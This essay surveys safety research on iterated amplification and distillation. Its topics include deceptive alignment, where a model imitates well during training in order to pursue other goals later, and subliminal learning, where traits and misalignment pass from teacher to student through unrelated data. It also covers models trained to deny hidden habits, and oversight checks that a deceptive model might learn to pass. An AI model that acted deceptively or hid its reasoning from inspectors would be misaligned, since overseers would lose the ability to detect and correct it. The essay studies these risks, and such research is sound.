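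For this reason, Hubinger doesn't think it's safe to amplify a model just because it behaves like someone trustworthy. If an imitation of Bob acts like Bob, and developers know nothing else about it, he expects it probably has some other objective that happens to have produced Bob-like behaviour so far. A model whose goal really was to imitate Bob could also be dangerous, since it might take over more computers to make its predictions more accurate. Hubinger thinks a goal that concerns only the model's own outputs, and not the state of the world, could avoid this. Developers would still need a way to train a model with such a goal.

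### An imitator that learns to plan first

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (David Krueger, 2019) describes one way an imitator could end up with the wrong goal. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a model that learns to predict them well will probably learn to plan, but it is unlikely to learn exactly the same way of planning. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a certain distance ahead, and the model infers a version of her planning without that limit. If a shopkeeper orders enough umbrellas for the autumn, a model that learned from her orders might try to secure umbrellas for the next century. A model that plans that far ahead has reasons to gather money and resist interference, whatever its goal.

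One reply was that the data would quickly rule this out. Someone who planned without limit would have behaved very differently from the shopkeeper, so a predictor that weighs hypotheses against her records would discard that hypothesis. Krueger thought this argument was very good, but he was picturing a neural network, which may learn in leaps. It might learn that planning explains the records before it learns the shopkeeper's limits and habits, and in between it would be a capable planner with the wrong aims.

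That interval could matter in IDA because the team's copies in the 2018 experiments came from a model that was still learning. A half-trained planner could therefore have joined the team and helped produce the next examples. Krueger also noted that the demonstrator needn't be human, as long as it makes decisions by planning far ahead. A commenter on his essay pointed out that Christiano by then hoped to imitate only a small part of human behaviour, simple enough to learn exactly, but added that the same problem would return at the later distillation steps, when the demonstrator is a team.

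### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter defend the opposite view in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025). They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and easy to distinguish from one. An advanced imitator should imitate well, so anyone who predicts this outcome needs a careful argument for every step. They reply to six such arguments, three of which bear most directly on IDA.

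They call Krueger's argument the "simplicity of optimality" argument, because it assumes that "achieve X as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would". They reply that a predictor has to explain all its data, so it would be odd to conclude that the shopkeeper acts like a human nearly everywhere but plans perfectly when she orders umbrellas. Her orders wouldn't look like perfect planning anyway, since even people thorough enough to spend hours on a paper's wording don't first take over the world to make sure the paper succeeds.

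This is a good reply about an imitator that has finished learning, but it doesn't address Krueger's half-trained imitator. It is also weaker when developers remove the demonstrator's mistakes, because those mistakes are evidence that the demonstrator was a limited planner. *AgentArk* and *Chain-of-Agents* kept only correct solutions, so they discarded some of that evidence.

The "Cartesian demon" argument comes from a 2016 essay by Christiano, who thinks it may hold for real systems. A powerful predictor assigns probabilities to many explanations of its data. One explanation is that intelligent beings in another, simulated world are producing the data on purpose. These beings imitate humans accurately until the predictor assigns a high probability to this explanation, then make a well-timed "mistake" that serves their interests in our world.

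Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings are an unnecessary part of this explanation. The beings would have to choose our world from among all the worlds worth influencing, and it is simpler to suppose that the data come from one of those worlds with no beings involved. If describing the beings took 40 extra bits, the explanation that includes them would start with about a trillionth of the weight of the simpler one, and that ratio wouldn't change while both predicted the same data. Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation with the beings really were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives too. Hubinger notes that Christiano's argument relies on an ideal predictor that no computer could run, so practical approximations might be completely safe.

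The third argument concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue another goal later. Suppose the network contains a planner with its own goal. The planner knows that training will change its weights if it imitates badly, so it imitates well until developers deploy it. Training can't distinguish it from an honest imitator by its outputs. Cohen and Hutter trace the argument to a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others, but point out that its examples concern reinforcement learning and not imitation. They make two further objections:

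1. The planner has no reason to hold these beliefs. Its job is to help the network make one prediction, and it has never seen its choices affect anything outside that computation. It needn't think of itself as part of a world that continues after the next weight update.
2. The planner can't protect itself. Some other part of the network must work out what a human would do, and during training the planner only has to approve the result. In their words, "A rock could do that." Training should therefore replace the planner with something simpler, or use its weights for something more helpful.

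I find the first objection less convincing for an imitator that starts out as a language model. Such a model has read about neural networks, training and deployment, so it doesn't have to invent the idea that it is in training. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) cites evidence that as reinforcement learning continues, models more often mention that they are being evaluated. But that evidence comes from reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that imitation alone would lead a model to use this knowledge.

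Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the second objection depends on how the network is built. If the planner and the part that predicts humans use the same weights, training can't remove one without affecting the other. They still expect the planner to fade, just as a network that learned to recognise both painters and musicians would get worse at recognising musicians if it were then trained only on paintings. They say this argument isn't conclusive.

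### When the demonstrator is a team of copies

One reader accepted Cohen and Hutter's conclusion but rejected their basic argument. The reader argued that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to, so we can infer little from this about what people would do if they could. There are no data on how humans behave with overwhelming power. The reader thought imitators would be safe mainly because they wouldn't be powerful enough to take over.

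Another reader replied that most people lose interest in more wealth long before they could control the world, and that people usually gain power gradually. A good imitator would share both tendencies. The first reader agreed about attitudes to risk but doubted that so few people would accept enormous wealth without others' consent.

This dispute is harder to avoid for IDA, which can't rely on the imitator being weak because it is meant to produce systems more capable than any human. The premise about human history also doesn't apply directly when the demonstrator is a team of AI copies. No such team has taken over the world, but they have existed only briefly and had little opportunity. A copy that allowed human extinction might also lose nothing it was trained to value, whereas a human would lose her own life and family.

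The argument is still right that an imitator that seized control would be a bad imitation of a team that wouldn't. But the reason to expect the team to behave well is Christiano's inductive argument, which fails if any round adds a new goal. *AI 2027*'s version trains with rewards, so even the comparison with Cohen and Hutter's imitators fails. Cohen and Hutter consider the risk from imitators small in contrast to the risk from systems trained to be as competent as possible.

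### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass from team to imitator without appearing in any example. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. The basic experiment goes as follows:

1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. Ask it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437 and 362, for instance, it might write 654, 823 and 571.
3. Discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
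4. Train a student, which starts as the same model but without the instruction about owls, to write the remaining replies.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often says "owl". Cloud and colleagues also found that training a student on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher could make the student misaligned. The effect was strongest when both came from the same base model, and it mostly disappeared when they came from different model families.

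Later researchers disagreed about when the effect occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that freezes a model's weights and adds a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how many directions it can move the model in. With 10,000 examples, the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights.

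Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. They trained a student model, whose teacher favored wolves, with a prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers. When the prompt identified it as Qwen, its real name, the figure was about 1%. They concluded that subliminal learning is fragile. This fragility is also a safety concern, because an inherited trait might show up only in a context that nobody tests.

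Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, then showed that a student can acquire the teacher's trait without LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need larger ones. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, students with the lowest ranks acquired the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 replies from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. But with 500,000 different examples, the effect was strong even when they trained all the weights.

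Repeating old examples had a different effect from adding new ones. At higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 examples transferred less of the preference than two passes over 25,800. Penalties that keep the student close to its original weights made the transfer stronger, although one might expect them to block side effects. Feng and colleagues suggest that these methods all favour simple changes to the model, and that "prefer cats" may be a simpler change than memorising thousands of lists.

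The method works better on some models and traits than on others. In *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026), a teacher given its trait through a prompt had a meaningful effect on only one of four models, and it failed to pass on the phrase "AI is superior to humans". The effect also extends beyond text. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences for animals and faces passed through an unrelated task involving images and numbers, and that more data strengthened them.

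### Why the same starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the role of the base model. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step of size ε in the direction u. The student then trains to match the teacher's output on some input, which can be completely unrelated to what the teacher learned. The argument, for a squared-error loss, is:

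1. The teacher has moved only slightly, so its output differs from the student's by about εJu. Here J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes.
2. One small training step moves the student's weights by ηεJᵀJu, where η is the learning rate.
3. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's direction is proportional to u · JᵀJu = ‖Ju‖². A squared length can't be negative.

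The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the two outputs are already the same. If the teacher took the step that most quickly reduces its own training loss, the student's step reduces that loss too. The theorem doesn't cover other changes that the teacher's step happened to cause. The usual loss for language models leads to the same conclusion.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and its trait is measured by the first weight plus twice the second. Training the teacher on this trait raises its first weight by 1 unit and its second by 2. The unrelated output is three times the first weight minus the second, so the teacher's output rises by 3 − 2 = 1. To match it, the student raises its first weight by 3 small units and lowers its second by 1. The student's trait still grows, by 3 − 2 = 1 small unit, even though its second weight moved in the opposite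 direction from the teacher's. A different trait that depended only on the second weight would have grown in the teacher but shrunk in the student. The theorem allows this because the teacher wasn't trained on that trait.

The theorem covers a single small training step from identical weights, while real students take thousands of steps. It also doesn't directly cover teachers that get their trait from a prompt, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. It shows that a student can inherit a trait without a hidden message in the data, but it doesn't predict how strong the trait will be.

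### What a model may inherit from its own copies

IDA can easily meet the condition about starting weights. If developers continue training the previous imitator, as in the 2018 system, the new one keeps the old one's traits unless training removes them. If they start again from the original base model, the new imitator still shares that base with the copies on the team, so it would be in the position of the student in Cloud and colleagues' experiments. It would also train on large amounts of new data every round, which Feng and colleagues found strengthens the effect.

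Both good and bad traits could pass on in this way. An imitator might inherit its predecessors' honesty even if none of the examples tests it, which would support Christiano's inductive argument. But developers couldn't remove an unwanted trait by deleting every example that shows it. Starting the imitator from unrelated weights should make such transfer less likely, although in another experiment, called phantom transfer, preferences passed between model families through ordinary answers. Later work traced much of that effect to very subtle clues in the text.

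Repeated self-imitation can also make a model worse even if it has no hidden trait. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) repeatedly trained two 14-billion-weight models on their own responses to 20 prompts, with "Excellent" as the feedback, then tested how often they complied with harmful requests. Compliance rose in nearly every case, even when up to three-quarters of the training prompts were harmless. The exception was one model trained on its own current outputs with the fewest harmful prompts. These experiments had no team to improve the answers between rounds, so they don't test IDA.

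### Whether misaligned behaviour survives distillation

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested three kinds of distillation. They made a teacher misaligned by training it on one narrow kind of bad response, such as harmful medical advice. A student that started from the original, aligned weights then learned from this teacher on harmless prompts. The student either copied the teacher's text, matched the teacher's full probabilities on that text, or wrote its own text and learned from the teacher's score for each token.

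Misalignment passed from teacher to student under all three methods: copying the teacher's text, matching its full probabilities, and on-policy distillation. The on-policy student never saw any text written by the teacher, yet it became about as misaligned as the student that matched probabilities, and more misaligned than the one that copied text. Developers who use on-policy distillation to keep an imitator from diverging from the team should therefore check the teacher's goals as well as the content of the data.

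The misalignment spread more readily across subjects than across types of task. A student of a teacher that gave bad medical advice would be more likely to give bad financial advice than to write misleading medical summaries. Tests that cover many subjects but only one type of task could therefore miss most of the problem. Askin and colleagues also found that good examples of almost any single kind, or an aligned teacher, restored good behaviour broadly.

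That recovery may be incomplete. *Imprinting* (2026) compared students of a teacher trained to accept harm with students of the ordinary teacher. After both received the same alignment training, the students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less. Ordinary tests would have shown little sign of the change in the teacher. Training Qwen3-32B to accept harm lowered its harm-avoidance score from 0.51 to 0.25, but its score on a general knowledge test stayed at 0.74 and its failure rate on a standard safety test rose only from 4.5% to 5.5%.

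### Using distillation to remove a bad goal

Distillation might also avoid passing on a bad goal. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes training a weaker, trusted model to imitate a powerful model that may be misaligned. The weaker model could be the powerful model as it was before reinforcement learning. Developers would choose examples that show the powerful model's skills but not its bad habits.

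Suppose a model learned to program by reinforcement learning and often cheated on the tests. Developers might not have been able to remove all the cheating during training, because the model was also learning useful skills from the same attempts. Afterwards, they can choose new tasks on which it works honestly, filter out any remaining cheating, and train the older model on the rest. This takes far less compute than the original training, so they can try several versions.

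Redwood Research rates such methods as mildly to moderately promising. Some bad examples may be too subtle to filter out. Even clean examples might carry enough information to recreate the powerful model's internal structure, including its goals, and subliminal learning is a concrete example of this risk. Training may also tend to produce deceptive models for reasons unrelated to the examples, in which case distillation would probably produce another one.

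A more speculative hope is that the student would learn to predict several possible schemers instead of becoming one. These schemers would behave alike on the training examples but might use different strategies elsewhere, so developers would have a better chance of catching at least one.

Prasanna and colleagues tested ways to pass one model's skill to another without also passing on an unwanted trait. The teacher was a Qwen model prompted to love one animal, and it answered math problems and everyday questions. They removed every answer that mentioned the animal, then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the rest.

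| Training data | Student names the animal | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 different examples, used once | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 different examples, used 16 times | 2% | about the same |
| Questions reworded | 22% | 78% |
| Answers reworded in sections | 11% | 73% |
| Whole answers reworded | 5% | 53% |

Repeating a small set of examples worked best in this table. This result fits Feng and colleagues' finding that new examples strengthen the effect, but it conflicts with Tiapkin and colleagues' advice to use varied data against teacher hacking. The two experiments measured different flaws, so developers can't assume that one choice of data will prevent both.

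Another method added an instruction during training saying that the student loved the animal, then removed it for the test. Because the instruction could account for the trait, the student didn't have to acquire it as a habit. The student kept the mathematical skill, but the method worked well only when the instruction named the trait precisely. Developers who don't know a team's goal couldn't write that instruction. A preference for an animal is also much simpler than a plan to betray someone.

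### Checking for deception during training

Hubinger's comparison of safety proposals includes two ways to add checks to imitation. In both, the team inspects the model it is training.

The first is intermittent oversight, in which the human and the current team inspect each new model before its copies replace those on the team. They use tools that read the model's internal activity and search for inputs that make it misbehave. If the model fails, developers can correct it or start again. This is a form of informed oversight, with the team as the more capable judge.

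The team is at least as strong as the earlier systems that the model learned to imitate, but the new model may be stronger than those systems. It has to compress the team's work to be useful, and it could find a better method while compressing it. Even a weaker model might manage to hide something if hiding it is easier than finding it. The inspections also have to be frequent, because a model that is already deceptive may start to disguise its reasoning.

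The second approach, relaxed adversarial training, makes inspection part of the loss:

L(θ) = L_imitation(θ) + λ · P(catastrophe, as judged by the team)

where λ sets how much weight the warning receives. Training then pushes the model away from signs of deception from the start, before it has learned to hide them. The danger is that the model learns to pass the inspection without becoming safe. It also needs much more of the team's time.

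With either approach, Hubinger suggests that the team check the model for myopia, a simpler property than deception. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the ideal tree of humans would say, and not by the output's later consequences, so it has no reason to behave well now in order to gain something later. This check requires developers to be able to recognise myopia inside a network. If they trained the model for approval instead of imitation, it would also have an incentive to fool the humans who inspect it.

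### What inspections found in 2026

Prasanna and colleagues tried using distillation as an inspection tool. They used 14 altered versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Each version had a hidden habit, such as subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and had been further trained to deny it. For each version, they recorded its answers to ordinary questions and trained a copy of the original Llama model to match them. Then they asked both the altered versions and the trained copies about themselves.

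| Instructions during questioning | Teachers that admitted the habit | Students that admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the model | 4% | 16% |
| Request for honesty | 7% | 40% |
| Direct request to reveal hidden behaviour | 22% | 65% |

The figures are average admission rates, and each student's rate comes from the point in training when it admitted to its habit most often. Another model, given three random answers and not told what to look for, identified at least the topic of the habit in 78% of cases for students and 38% for teachers. Students of an unaltered teacher hardly ever "admitted" to 12 of the 14 habits, so distillation wasn't simply producing false confessions.

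Most of this knowledge seems to have passed subliminally. One habit was to become much more cheerful as a conversation went on. No single answer can show this, but the students still described the habit more than 80% of the time when asked directly. Removing every example that visibly showed a habit didn't significantly change how often students admitted it. This is stronger evidence that complicated behaviour can pass between related models than the animal experiments provide.

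For some habits, the student's admissions rose and then fell during training. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that the student learned the habit first and learned to deny it later. If that also happens in IDA, developers should inspect the imitator throughout training, because it may reveal something partway through that it hides by the end.

The method worked much less well in two other cases. Students with 8 billion weights admitted the habits 18% of the time, even with the same training data. When the teachers had learned denial by a different training method, students admitted the habits 7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the teachers. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words named the habit in 32–41% of attempts on the first group of teachers, but in only 5–6% on the second. The second group may have hidden the habit better or lost the ability to recognise it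 in themselves.

Either explanation is a problem for relaxed adversarial training. The models in the second group still had their habits after being trained not to admit them, but questioning and the internal tool were both much less useful. None of these models was trying to evade inspection in pursuit of a long-term goal, and Prasanna and colleagues say that no existing test model does so reliably. Until researchers have a test model that does, they can't measure how often an overseer would catch an imitator doing the same.

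## Why a frozen imitator may not copy the team's learning over time

Suppose a team of agents takes over a company's payroll software. In the first week, the team breaks things because nobody wrote down why the overtime rules work as they do. After six months, it knows the software well and can fix problems in an hour that used to take a day. A frozen imitator trained on the sixth month's records could copy the team as it was then. If the company then expanded into a country with different tax rules, the team would get better at the new work over the following months, but the imitator might not.

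*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability "to keep improving throughout its existence". Most current language models lack it, since they retain nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software saves notes for them. In the strict sense, continual learning means the weights change while the system is in use. In IDA, the weights change only when developers train the next imitator, so every copy on a team has frozen weights until the round ends.

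### Byrnes's argument

In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that imitation can't teach a frozen model to learn continually. His example is a deep Q-network, a type of program from 2013 that learns to play video games by trial and error. The argument runs as follows:

1. The Q-network starts by moving at random in the game Breakout. An update rule keeps changing its weights so that later moves earn more points, and over a million steps it becomes good at the game.
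2. A transformer trains on the record of this whole process, learning to predict each move from what came before. Developers then freeze its weights and let it play by making the moves it predicts.
3. The transformer may play as well as the Q-network did at some point in the record. To copy the *learning*, it would also have to keep improving over the next ten million moves and discover strategies that the record doesn't contain.
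4. The Q-network would get there through millions of weight changes, each building on the last. The transformer would have to reproduce their combined effect using only its activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads its context.
5. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice. The only practical way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out, and a system that does so is running the learning algorithm itself, not imitating it.

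This limit applies to imitators with frozen weights, not to all imitators. An ideal predictor that could consider every computable algorithm would eventually settle on the Q-network's own algorithm, including its update rule, so it would keep improving as the Q-network does. Training a transformer searches a much narrower set and finds the fixed weights that most closely imitate the Q-network.

Byrnes accepts that a transformer can imitate a small number of weight updates within its context, as researchers showed in 2022. A future model might therefore reproduce what a building full of brilliant people would do in one minute. But if those people stayed sealed inside for a century, they would develop entirely new sciences, and he doesn't think a frozen model could reproduce that. Similarly, he thinks language models can imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying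 an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not the learning process that takes him from one to the other.

### What algorithm distillation showed

Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind had already tried something close to Byrnes's example in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They recorded reinforcement learning programs learning many different tasks, then trained one transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Each history covered several attempts at a task, so the transformer could predict well only if it took account of the program's improvement. The researchers then tested the transformer on new tasks with its weights fixed.

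In one task, Dark Room, the agent has 20 moves to reach a particular unmarked square on a grid of 81, and only a reward tells it that it has arrived. The frozen transformer did poorly at first, then improved over repeated attempts until it was close to optimal. A transformer trained only on expert play failed to learn in most of the tasks. The method needed a context long enough to hold two to four attempts to work well.

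The transformer could have produced these results without having learned how to learn. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's …* points out that the versions of a task differ only in where the reward is, so the agent knows all it needs to after one success. The transformer could therefore search at random until it succeeds once, then return to the same square every time.

Another of Laskin and colleagues' tests is harder to explain in this way. The transformer had 100 pulls on a slot machine with ten arms. In training, the odd-numbered arms were better 95% of the time, but in the test the even-numbered arms were. The transformer did nearly as well as the standard algorithm it had learned from, so it hadn't just memorised which arms usually pay. In a similar experiment, a commenter on Byrnes's argument trained a small network on 50 steps of the same algorithm, and the network kept learning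 successfully until step 100.

Frozen networks can therefore copy some learning algorithms. But the slot-machine algorithm needs to store only how often it has tried each arm and how well each has paid, which is 20 numbers for ten arms. The game program AlphaZero stores what it has learned in about 30 million weights, so copying the slot-machine algorithm is weak evidence that a transformer could track changes on that scale.

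Laskin and colleagues also ran their source programs until the programs had mastered their tasks, so the transformer's training data included expert play on similar tasks. The transformer learned new tasks faster than the source programs had, but the programs eventually reached slightly higher scores. The results therefore don't show that the transformer could play better than the experts in its training data.

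A better test would be to stop recording while the source program is still mediocre, and see whether the transformer improves beyond anything in the record. Byrnes suggested this test to a reader who had offered a later system of the same kind as a counterexample, because a graph of its results showed the imitator improving faster than the program it had learned from. Byrnes compared this to watching a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game, then doing it yourself in two. You have learned how to beat that opponent, but you haven't necessarily become better at learning. The reader conceded that they had misread the graph, since the source program had probably trained for much longer than it showed. The equivalent test for IDA would be to train an imitator on a team's first three months of work and see whether it reaches the team's sixth-month standard on its own.

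### Notes and the linear-algebra test

A team of language models has an advantage over the Q-network because it can write down what it learns. An agent that traces a payroll error to the holiday calendar can leave a note so that later agents check there first. One reader argued that a model could also invent a concept, write an explanation of it, and use the concept whenever the explanation is in its context. The stored results of reading that explanation would then work much like changed weights. The reader thought current models were bad at this, but that reinforcement learning could train them to do it, though inefficiently.

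Byrnes replied that notes can store information but not understanding. He imagined training a language model on data that excludes all linear algebra and everything that depends on it. Developers would then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and ask it questions the books don't answer. Byrnes strongly predicts the model would fail, although he says nobody has run the experiment.

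His reason is that the model can do only a limited amount of computation per answer. Understanding a sentence about eigenvectors requires understanding matrices and matrix multiplication, and the model has to rebuild that understanding from the text for every new token. A student reading the same book changes as she learns, so by chapter nine she no longer has to work out what a matrix is.

The reader answered that writing gets around this limit, because whatever the last layer works out can return to the first layer as text. Byrnes didn't think this helped, because the textbooks already contain clear explanations and the model's own notes would only add to them. The question is then whether *any* text could explain a deep new idea to a frozen model well enough for it to use the idea straight away. The reader thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to find such text by trying many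 explanations, choosing analogies that suit it, and noticing when an explanation isn't working.

Proofs show that a transformer can carry out long calculations by writing down each step, but they don't settle whether a frozen imitator can copy the team's learning over time. Byrnes agrees that a model could follow any procedure this way, but says it could do so without understanding what it is doing. Yudkowsky similarly doubted whether copies that know only arithmetic could invent an advanced training method together. Byrnes raises the doubt about a single model reading its own notes.

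The closest experiment so far gives him some support. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained language models on text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers, and tested whether they could learn to program from examples in their context. Even with 100 attempts at each problem, the models produced only one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one of the better results, the model saw a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

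The models did far worse than identical ones trained on web pages, but they improved slowly as they got larger. The test was also harder in some ways than the one Byrnes describes. The models saw a few example programs instead of a textbook, and errors in the scanned books made their training less efficient. The largest had only 13 billion weights, so a much larger one might do better.

Before the results of autumn 2026, Byrnes also cited mathematicians' impression that language models had not come up with useful new concepts. That December, djbinder's analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples. These results make it much harder to argue that AI systems can't do original mathematics.

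But these results don't test the claim about pure imitation, because developers also train leading models by reinforcement learning. And the models had learned existing mathematics in training, so they didn't have to learn a whole field from their context.

### Wyeth's proposal

The same disagreement came up in 2025 over a relative of IDA called adversarially robust augmentation and distillation. Cole Wyeth, who studies the theory of intelligent agents, proposed the following loop:

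1. Start with a principal, such as a person, whose values people endorse.
2. Train an advisor that is slightly more intelligent than the principal.
3. Let the principal consult the advisor under strict rules, designed so that taking its advice never leaves the principal worse off on average.
4. Record what the two of them do together, and train a new model to imitate it.
5. Make this model the next principal, and repeat.

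In IDA, the added ability comes from many copies working together, while here it comes from the advisor, which developers train by ordinary methods and don't have to trust. The rules are meant to make its advice safe to use.

One of Wyeth's examples shows how such rules could work. The principal can take $6 or accept a gamble, which picks one of ten puzzles at random and pays $10 if that puzzle's solution has a certain property. About half of all solutions have it. The principal can check a solution but can't find one. If the advisor solves seven puzzles and all seven solutions have the property, the gamble is worth at least 0.7 × $10 = $7, so the principal should take the gamble.

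If the advisor shows only five winning solutions, it may have solved the other five and hidden them because they lose. In the worst case the gamble is worth $5, so the principal should refuse. But suppose the other five are too hard even for the advisor. It can't have hidden their solutions, so each still has an even chance of paying, and the gamble is worth

0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × $10 = $7.50

The principal should then accept. Wyeth hadn't worked out rules for realistic advice, and he later doubted that the plan was workable as it stood. The second calculation depends on knowing what the advisor can't compute, but a language model may have stored the results of a huge amount of computation during training.

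Byrnes objected to the fourth step because a human principal can spend months learning a new subject, but a frozen imitation of her can't. He thought the first distillation would therefore be "a giant and unrecoverable step backwards in capabilities". The objection applies equally to IDA if its first team includes a person.

### From Elo 2500 to Elo 3500

Byrnes suggested a test case to clarify the disagreement. Developers train AlphaZero at chess by having it play against itself, and stop when it reaches an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. They then train a transformer on records of AlphaZero's whole rise from beginner to that level. The question is whether the transformer could continue the trend to 3500 with no weight updates and no self-play.

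The gap is enormous. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(1000/400)) ≈ 0.003

or about three points from a thousand games. The transformer would have to become that much better than anything in its training data.

Wyeth first said the claim was "certainly false". But he expected researchers to solve continual learning before AI reached human-level generality, and thought the solution would also work for imitators. Byrnes asked why an imitator could then continue humanity's progress in science but not AlphaZero's progress in chess. Wyeth replied that he hadn't realised the question covered future methods of imitation. He said imitation would work with those methods, as long as the imitator could use the same chess simulator and play about as many games as AlphaZero.

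He pointed to another commenter's idea for how this might be done, which used Go as an example. A language model would write out a position with an estimate of how good each move is, explore the most likely continuations in text, and correct its estimates. A context of 200,000 tokens can hold about 200 positions. The model would then train on the corrected estimates and move on to the next position.

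Wyeth's second answer therefore addresses a different question. Byrnes had ruled out self-play and weight updates, but the revised version allows a huge number of games, and the commenter's method also changes the weights. Neither Wyeth nor Byrnes thought today's methods could make a frozen transformer continue to 3500.

When they returned to the subject in 2026, Wyeth suggested that training a model to imitate a person could also teach it how she learns, and that it would then update itself in the same way while running. Byrnes agreed that this was possible in principle if developers already had a set of learning algorithms that included the human one, since imitation would only have to pick out the right one. He then asked why developers wouldn't just run a million fast copies of that person and skip the rest of the plan. Wyeth said it might be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000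 years, partly because nobody has lived that long, so nobody knows what the right behaviour would be.

### Safety after the imitator starts to learn

The chess case shows that an imitator without continual learning can't do what the original team could do over several months. But continual learning may let something other than the original imitation shape the imitator's behaviour, so Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are safe no longer covers the whole system.

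Byrnes illustrates the second problem with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose an agent learns to be kind to the ghosts by imitating people who are. If developers then let it keep learning from the score, it will soon stop being kind, because kindness earns no points. Starting with imitation doesn't ensure that the behaviour will survive later training.

Developers already update some models this way. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has used reinforcement learning on its users' sessions to update a coding model as often as every five hours. If the members of a team in IDA learned like this, the team's aims could change by the end of a round, and the next imitator would copy the changed aims.

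Wyeth proposes having the imitator learn the way people learn, with no other objective. This would avoid the Pac-Man problem, but it requires a method that nobody has demonstrated. Even a perfect copy of how someone learns might not keep her present values, because people's values also change as they learn.

### Writing the team's notes into the weights

IDA may offer a middle option, since it already updates the weights by imitation once per round. The payroll team could keep notes for six months, and developers could then train the next imitator to match the team's work without seeing the notes. The new weights would contain some of what the team had learned, without any use of reward. When a reader suggested a loop like this, Byrnes replied that the learning would come from the code that collects data and retrains the model, not from imitation learning. But Christiano's safety argument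 depends on what the model is trained to do, and each update here would still train it to imitate.

This kind of training is called context distillation. If c is a document, x is a question and y is an answer, developers look for new weights θ_c that minimise

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θc(y | x) )

averaged over many questions. The teacher is the model with the document in its context, and the student is the same model without it. Normally each new document needs its own training run. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, instead trained a hypernetwork, a network whose output is a set of weights for another network. It reads a document once and produces a LoRA correction to the model's weights.

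They tested it on a language model with 2 billion weights. The table shows scores on questions about long documents, as a share of the model's score when it can read the document.

| How the document enters the weights | Score | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test question itself | 90% | 40 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86% | 0.2 seconds |
| Training on 25 generated questions | 75% | 465 seconds |

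The first row is an upper limit, because in practice developers wouldn't know the question in advance. Doc-to-LoRA came close to that limit in a small fraction of the time. In another test, it stored a number hidden in texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, although the model can normally read only 8,000 at once.

Later work applied the idea to much larger models. *Internalizer* (2026) writes documents of up to 4,096 tokens into a model with 284 billion weights. Given only the document's preceding words, the model then predicts the next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than before. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) lists related methods for storing videos and whole codebases.

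These tests mostly measure whether a model can recall or use what a document says, and the payroll team learned more than that in six months. The method also limits the student to what the same model can do with the document in view. If that model can't follow a linear algebra textbook, the student will learn to be confused in the same way.

Repeated updates might raise this ceiling. A model could write chapter one into its weights, read chapter two with those new weights, and continue this way through the book. By the time it reached eigenvectors, its early layers would already encode what it had learned about matrices. Byrnes says a frozen model lacks this. Doc-to-LoRA doesn't test the idea, because it splits a long document into pieces, converts each one separately and joins the results. *vSFT* (2026) comes closer, using a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights repeatedly as it works,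 in response to a supervisor's written feedback.

Byrnes considers Doc-to-LoRA a good idea but not real continual learning. He also doubts that language models in a closed loop could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. If he is right, IDA could not achieve much of what it is supposed to. A reader objected that a newly published mathematics system seemed to do roughly this. Byrnes replied that time would tell, but pointed out that the system relied on software to check its proofs, whereas people developed mathematics for centuries without such software.
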